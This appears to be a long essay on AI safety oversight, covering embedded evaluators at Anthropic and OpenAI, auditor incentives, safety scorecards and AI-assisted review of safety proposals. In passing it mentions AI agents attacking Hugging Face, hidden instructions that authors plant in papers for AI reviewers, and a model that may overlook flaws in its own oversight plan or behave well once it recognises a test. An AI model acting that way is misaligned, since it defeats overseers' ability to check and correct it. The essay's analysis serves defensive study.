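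Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started work. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can dispute a redaction in public without revealing what it covered.

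These terms followed a disagreement. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

Anthropic is also developing two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Some secrecy about these weapons is easy to justify, because a detailed account of a weak safeguard could help somebody make one. But a company could also use the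 approval rule to suppress an embarrassing finding, so it would be better to let a third party decide which details are dangerous.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four have relevant expertise, but none appears to have the access that Altman promised. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

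| Assessor | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's risk assessment teams can, with the exceptions above | Its findings, subject to narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Two reports, subject to redactions and a rule about what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | A report on released models only, subject to redactions |
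| Goodfire at OpenAI | The insides of models, during and after training | Some findings, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. Time should be less of a problem than in the Hugging Face investigation, because the team will have roughly 500 working days in total, compared with 18 at most. Apollo will examine the four claims about subversion used earlier to illustrate a safety case.

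The rule about staff could be a bigger problem, because Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend. If Apollo can see the gap in the logs, it can report it. If it can't, and OpenAI declines to confirm the gap, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would learn more if every assessor also published how many confirmations it asked for, on what subjects, and how many it got.

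OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo can interview. If someone who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says in an NPR report that staff help assessors find their blind spots (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She also criticises the lack of access to Slack, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

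Von Arx's objection seems right. Before the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring. An assessor could have learned this by talking privately with either employee, but might not have found it in the technical documents. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it described as violations of its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were the first authors on the joint paper about readable reasoning. In a CNBC article republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), both say they believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell which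 account is true, but Balesni reports that former colleagues are now afraid to engage with third parties, which would make an assessment less informative in either case.

Transluce's six-week pilot, due to start in early December, has a different weakness. The agreement gives Transluce access to at least one internal model but forbids it to publish results about internal-only models. The public knows least about these models, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face included internal models. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company will see them. Transluce will also publish which access requests OpenAI approved or declined. This should discourage OpenAI from refusing without good reason.

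METR will choose its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one training run and the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledged that this scope is smaller than METR had proposed. Goodfire's role looks even less like an independent assessment. It will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, which Mowshowitz thought resembled contract work. This help could make the models safer, perhaps more than another report would, but it doesn't give outsiders an independent judgment.

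He also argued that people should welcome the programme, which OpenAI adopted voluntarily, but make clear that it falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, when it should be easier to see whether access is growing.

### Who pays the assessor

Anthropic's October announcement says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but it still has a reason not to upset a business partner. A group of evaluators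 published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Transluce avoids part of the problem by taking no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and office space. Anthropic has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Assessors can criticise a company more easily when it isn't paying them, but donors then have to fund the inspection of some of the richest firms in the world. Both companies still choose their assessors, so even an unpaid assessor has a reason to soften its criticism if it wants to be invited back.

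An experiment in another industry provides good evidence that these incentives matter. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly selected some factories for a different system, in which auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

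AI companies could pay into a similar fund, and its managers could assign the assessors. Random assignment would work less well with so few qualified bodies, and each would need security checks before it could start. But even if only three assessors were approved, having someone outside the company choose between them would remove some of the pressure on assessors to please the company.

### Public scorecards

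The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes grades for AI companies twice a year, even if they refuse all of these arrangements. The summer edition is Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute collects evidence on a list of indicators, and an independent panel of technical and governance experts grades each company. In a short summary, the Future of Life Institute (2026) says that the index covers nine companies in six areas and aims to create reputational pressure by making their safety practices visible and comparable.

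*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic received the highest grade in July 2026, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with Cs. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Poor grades evidently weren't enough to prevent this, though the companies might have retreated further without them.

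The panel works mainly from published documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Fortune (2025) reports that only five of the eight companies answered the survey for the December 2025 edition. In an earlier survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the outside bodies that had tested its o3 model and said they had received both early and near-final versions. Answers like this are useful, but the panel can't go into the company and check them.

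Companies can therefore raise their grades by publishing more, even if their practices stay the same. This is partly useful, because outsiders need something to read. Google DeepMind made the opposite complaint in July 2025, saying that the index and another rating left out some of its safety work. It may well have been right, but a company that wants credit for unpublished work can let an assessor verify it.

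An overall grade can also hide the result that matters most. In December 2025 every company got a D or an F for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems much more capable than people. If the six areas counted equally, a company with an F there and a B in each of the others would average 2.5 out of 4, between a C+ and a B−. Anyone using the index to choose between companies should look up each company's lowest grade first.

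## Using AI to read and criticise proposals

Short of time, investigators of the Hugging Face break-in used AI agents for much of their reading. Most readers of safety proposals are short of time too, and a language model can write a critique of a paper or proposal (an AI review) for about a dollar. How far to rely on the model depends on the task. An editor loses a few minutes if eight of the model's ten suggested reviewers are unsuitable, but a company may adopt a flawed monitoring plan if the model misses the flaw.

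### Finding papers and people

A critic can ask a language model why three monitors might miss the same actions, and has a fair chance of getting the search term "common-cause failure", because the model was probably trained on reliability engineering as well as alignment research.

Invented references seem to be a manageable problem when the model can search the web. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, ran 1,356 references from 100 AI reviews through a checking program and looked up the ten doubtful ones by hand. They found one error, a real paper listed under the wrong venue. But they had told their system to ignore preprints when it searched for earlier work. The best objection to a safety proposal may well be in a preprint or a LessWrong comment, so an AI critic with those instructions could easily miss it.

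The peer-review newsletter Scalene (2026) lists novelty among the things language models assess worst. It describes a contest in which the UK research funder UKRI compared programs' novelty scores with researchers' judgements of 37,480 papers. The program that agreed with the researchers most won, but that doesn't show it would recognise an old idea they had forgotten.

Language models are better suited to finding reviewers, and this is first on the Alignment Journal's list of AI tools to build. In a 2016 survey, 75% of editors said the hardest part of their job was finding reviewers and getting them to accept. The journal's founders argue that models can draw on a lot of information about researchers' public work and translate between fields, and that an editor can ignore a bad suggestion. So far they have only a few encouraging anecdotes. They could test the tool by mixing its suggestions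 with an editor's and asking a specialist to rate them all without knowing where each came from.

### An AI review for every paper

The largest trial of complete AI reviews took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, in autumn 2025. Each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review got one clearly labelled AI review as well as at least two human ones. The AI review gave no score and didn't replace a human reviewer. Producing all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with a donation.

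Biswas and colleagues found that simply asking a model for a review gave poor results, so they had GPT-5 work in stages. It assessed the paper's main story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in turn, and could run code to check calculations. Then it drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

The organisers received 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI reviews had the biggest advantages in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). They were rated worse than human reviews for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). In written comments, the most common complaint was weak judgement of a paper's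 novelty and importance, followed by nitpicking and excessive length.

These ratings are opinions about usefulness, so they don't establish that the reviews were right. An author who has missed a fatal flaw can find a review thorough and helpful even if it missed the flaw too. Only 2,009 of the responses concerned AI reviews, fewer than one for every eleven papers, and people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. The overall averages also mix different groups, since authors supplied about two thirds of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. Authors may resent a human reviewer who gave them a low score, and the AI reviews gave no scores. The preference for AI reviews was indeed weaker among committee members.

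Committee members' answers suggest that AI and human reviews work best together. Of those who answered, 47% agreed that the AI review found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review changed their view of the paper.

### Errors planted by a language model

To measure accuracy more directly, Biswas and colleagues built a benchmark similar to the planted-error trials in medicine. They took 120 papers from the previous year's conference and had a language model insert one error at a time, which produced 783 altered papers. They then used the model again to judge whether each review had identified the error. The table compares the full system with a single prompt asking for a review. Two people checked a sample of 35 errors to see whether a reviewer ought to mention them.

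| Type of error | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system | Sampled errors both people considered valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Experiments | 52% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 26% | 45% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 43% | 64% | 22 of 35 |

The full system clearly beats the single prompt, but its 64% detection rate is hard to interpret because many of the planted errors weren't worth mentioning. If the sample is typical, the system's detection rate for valid errors could be from about 43% to 100%, depending on which errors it missed. The 64% also isn't comparable with the roughly 30% that medical reviewers found, because the papers and errors were different. A language model may be especially good at finding the kind of error that another language model would plant.

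The system sometimes found an error at one stage but left it out of the final review. The stage devoted to significance caught 53% of significance errors, but the final review mentioned only 45%. An organiser who uses a system like this should keep the notes from each stage.

The benchmark also doesn't count false alarms, which matter a great deal for screening. The Alignment Journal is working on a tool that points its editors to specific mistakes they can confirm by reading a paragraph or two. If the tool proves accurate, the journal may let it return flagged papers automatically, inviting authors to fix any real problems and resubmit. Suppose 20 of 100 submissions contain a serious error, and the tool catches 76% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the sound papers. It would return about 15 papers correctly and 8 by mistake, so about a third of the returned papers would be sound. The founders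 are right to start by showing the flags only to editors.

### Private advice to reviewers

AI can also help people write better reviews. ICLR tested this in a randomised trial in 2024, on reviews of submissions to its 2025 meeting. The trial, described in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), randomly selected 22,467 of 44,831 reviews for private, optional advice from a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The system sent advice on 18,946 and classed most of the others as good enough already. It flagged vague criticism, questions the paper had already answered and unprofessional remarks. For example, one reviewer asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

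Of the reviewers who received advice, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group. The advice cost about 50 cents a review, or roughly $3.50 for each extra revision. Two researchers compared 100 original reviews with the revised versions without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the advice, so the typical recipient's review improved much less, if at all.

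The system didn't suggest new objections, so a reviewer who had overlooked a broken proof could only get help phrasing the rest of the review. The trial is good evidence that AI can make criticism clearer, but it doesn't show whether AI helps reviewers find more flaws. NeurIPS designed an experiment for 2026 that compares reviewers with no AI help, reviewers who can use a model freely, and reviewers who use a model with more structured guidance. The senior reviewers who assess the results won't know which kind of help each reviewer had. No results seem to be available yet.

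*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a study that gives some reason for caution about what they will show. In the study, teams assessed whether social science results could be reproduced. Teams of people with AI help did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams working without AI.

### Ratings and disputes

The Unjournal compared its paid experts' ratings of 60 papers in economics and social science with ratings from GPT-5 Pro, which was given the same instructions (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026, *Just Ask the Model*). On overall quality, the model agreed with the experts at least as well as they agreed with each other, but this is a low standard because the experts disagreed a lot. The model also gave too many middling ratings, and it raised the experts' main concerns much more reliably for some papers than for others.

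In a review of a safety proposal, the concerns matter more than the rating, because a company can't learn from a score of 70 out of 100 that its monitors share a model. Famous names may also influence AI reviewers, as they do people. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment in which models favoured papers from elite institutions, so organisers should hide authors' names and affiliations from AI reviewers as well as human ones.

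Settling a dispute may be easier for a model than writing a review, since the two sides supply most of the arguments and evidence. The Alignment Journal is interested in a proposal by Allen-Zhu and Xu (2025), in which the author and the reviewer each try to convince an AI arbitrator. In the dispute over Kokotajlo's post, an arbitrator could have asked the reviewers to quote his supposed prediction of a trillion-fold increase in computing power, which the post didn't contain. But the proposal's experiments concerned a single rejected ICLR paper, and weaker AI judges have had mixed results in debates. The journal's founders expect arbitration to work better for factual disputes than for arguments about a paper's importance.

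### Judging arguments about AI risk

Most of these trials used papers that report data or experiments, whereas many safety proposals are arguments about systems that don't exist yet. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) describes the nearest test on that kind of material, which measures how well models judge arguments about AI risk, philosophy and decision theory. The main part of the index has 560 short texts that each take a position, and 1,461 critiques of them. Experts rated the critiques, and a model scores well if its ratings are close to theirs. Two smaller parts test whether the model's beliefs are consistent and how well it reasons about decision theory.

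The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the whole index. Cooper and colleagues put the highest achievable score at about 91, because even experts don't agree perfectly. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024, so the gap may soon close. But one researcher rated nearly all the critiques, so a high score largely means agreeing with her.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a model overrating a weak critique. A text claims to derive a moral conclusion from two facts: one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Claude Opus 4, an older model, rated the strength of this objection 0.9 out of 1, but the experts rated it close to 0. The objection fails because you can accept that Aunt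 Dahlia holds a belief without accepting the belief. The problem is the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

The model probably judged the bad critique favourably because it resembles a familiar and often correct objection. An AI judge could make the same mistake with a safety critique that repeats a well-known worry about monitors without showing that it applies to the plan.

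*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that a model agreed somewhat more closely with the expert ratings after being trained on them, mainly because it got better at recognising weak critiques. A judge like that could have saved the specialist some time after the hypothetical Saturday event.

Judging a critique is easier than finding a flaw that nobody has pointed out. There doesn't seem to be a published test in which AI critics read complete safety proposals and look for flaws known to specialists.

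### Research written by AI agents

Reviewers also have to deal with papers written by AI agents. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the quality of such papers by giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and additional computing power for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

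The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had run hundreds of experiments without much trouble, but they gave up on promising ideas after small, weak tests and then presented the failures as findings. The graders knew an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, though the problems they described were serious. Kirgis and colleagues got similar results from a second model on one of the questions and plan to test newer models.

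While the agents worked, a copy of the model reviewed each draft, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections the human graders later made. One grader complained that some of the traits under study "appear hand-picked", as the AI review had. But the serious objections appeared among many minor ones, and the agents added caveats when they should have started again. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts.

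This doesn't prove that the AI reviewer had good judgement, since it might have rejected any paper it saw. A fair test would have to include some good papers.

Reviewers spend time rejecting even weak papers, and submissions are increasing. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (Jessica, 2026) reports that ACL, a language-processing conference, received more than 17,000 papers in its latest submission cycle, up from about 10,000. The machine-learning journal TMLR used to receive 500 submissions in about 60 days and now receives 500 in 19 days. As reviews become less careful, researchers have more reason to submit sloppy papers in the hope of getting them accepted. If a weak paper has a 15% chance of acceptance each time, submitting it to four conferences in turn gives it a 48% chance of getting into one of them.

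TMLR is limiting how many papers each author can submit. AI screening could also help, but the better commercial AI reports cost about $30 each, so the Alignment Journal's founders expect to need a cheaper check first. Submission limits seem safer because they don't depend on a model recognising good work.

### Writing to please the model

Authors who expect an AI to read their work will write for it. *Review Arcade* (2026) cites an estimate that 7–15% of reviews at most of the conferences and journals in one study showed AI use beyond simple grammar correction. *Position*, an ICML paper that opposes AI-written reviews without more rigorous evaluation, found that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers, even when the research itself was no better. Authors can also hide instructions to the model in a paper's text, and *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*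 (2026) found that current models are still vulnerable to this.

Jessica argues that no automated check is immune to gaming, so organisers should decide which distortions they can accept. She separates checks for basic integrity, such as whether the references exist, from checks that are supposed to measure quality. Authors tend to adapt to the second kind by adding whatever scores well. For example, if a screening model gave higher scores to proposals with headings for the claim, threat and assumptions, many vague proposals would soon include those headings.

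A good defence is to use an AI model to find objections and let people do the scoring. An author may have to fix a real flaw to remove an objection, and a person can check whether the revision answers the objection or only sounds better.

### Anchoring and shared blind spots

A confident AI review may influence reviewers just as a confident member of a reading group can. The Alignment Journal therefore plans to show reviewers its AI report only after they have submitted their own first report. This could waste some time if the AI report raises a point they would have wanted to discuss, but it preserves their independent judgement. The plan has a gap because the journal also expects reviewers to use their own chatbots. Reviewers could close it by writing down their main objections before consulting one.

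If many reviewers consult similar models, their reports will become more alike. *Position* found that AI reviewers of ICLR 2026 papers agreed with each other too much, both on the same paper and across papers. Ten AI reviews of one proposal may cost only $10, but if they all come from the same model, they may miss the same flaws.

Human reviewers also have blind spots, which seem to differ somewhat from those of AI reviewers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that AI reviewers complained more often about missing comparisons with other methods, while people worried more about computing costs. This supports using both human and AI reviewers, and choosing models from different developers.

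A critic that often makes the same mistake can be worse than no critic. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) studied automated searches in which a language model criticised options during the search. The searches could tolerate random mistakes, but not mistakes that were consistently in one direction. The paper recommends running the same search without the critic before trusting the critic. Organisers of safety reviews could similarly have half their reviewers work without AI and compare how many real flaws each half finds.

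### When a computer can check the proof

Some AI-written work is much easier to check. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. One person would need well over a year to review them at four hours each, an optimistic pace for new mathematics. But many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

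Formal proof could help with the theoretical parts of safety proposals. It would probably have exposed the mistake in the 2025 debate theorem, because the conclusion wouldn't have followed from the faulty definition. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim in English, and that its assumptions are true of the real system. The one-in-a-thousand proof about the three monitors, for example, would pass in Lean even though the monitors share a model.

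### Models judging plans for their own oversight

If a company asks a model to review a plan for monitoring that model, it may have a reason to overlook a flaw. Even without hidden aims, the model may share the monitors' blind spots, especially if the company built the monitors from the same model.

Anthropic has used Claude to research ways of fixing alignment failures, and considers this work comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark measures whether a fix works. It cites an argument by Bowkis and colleagues (2026) that automated research is more dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, where flawed human judgement can let errors through. Reviewing an oversight plan is often that kind of task. People can check a flaw that an AI critic reports, and a working counterexample is valuable whoever finds it, but there is usually much less to check when the critic reports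 that the plan is sound. Companies should therefore use AI critics to find reasons against an oversight plan and give their approval very little weight.

They could also test for bias by planting flaws that are similarly hard to find in oversight plans and in other technical proposals. They would need about 93 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting that a model finds 70% of the flaws in the other proposals but only 50% in oversight plans. The reviews would cost a few hundred dollars at most, though preparing the proposals would take specialists much longer. A bad result would be a clear reason to find another reviewer. A good result would be only modestly reassuring, because a capable model might recognise the test and behave well.
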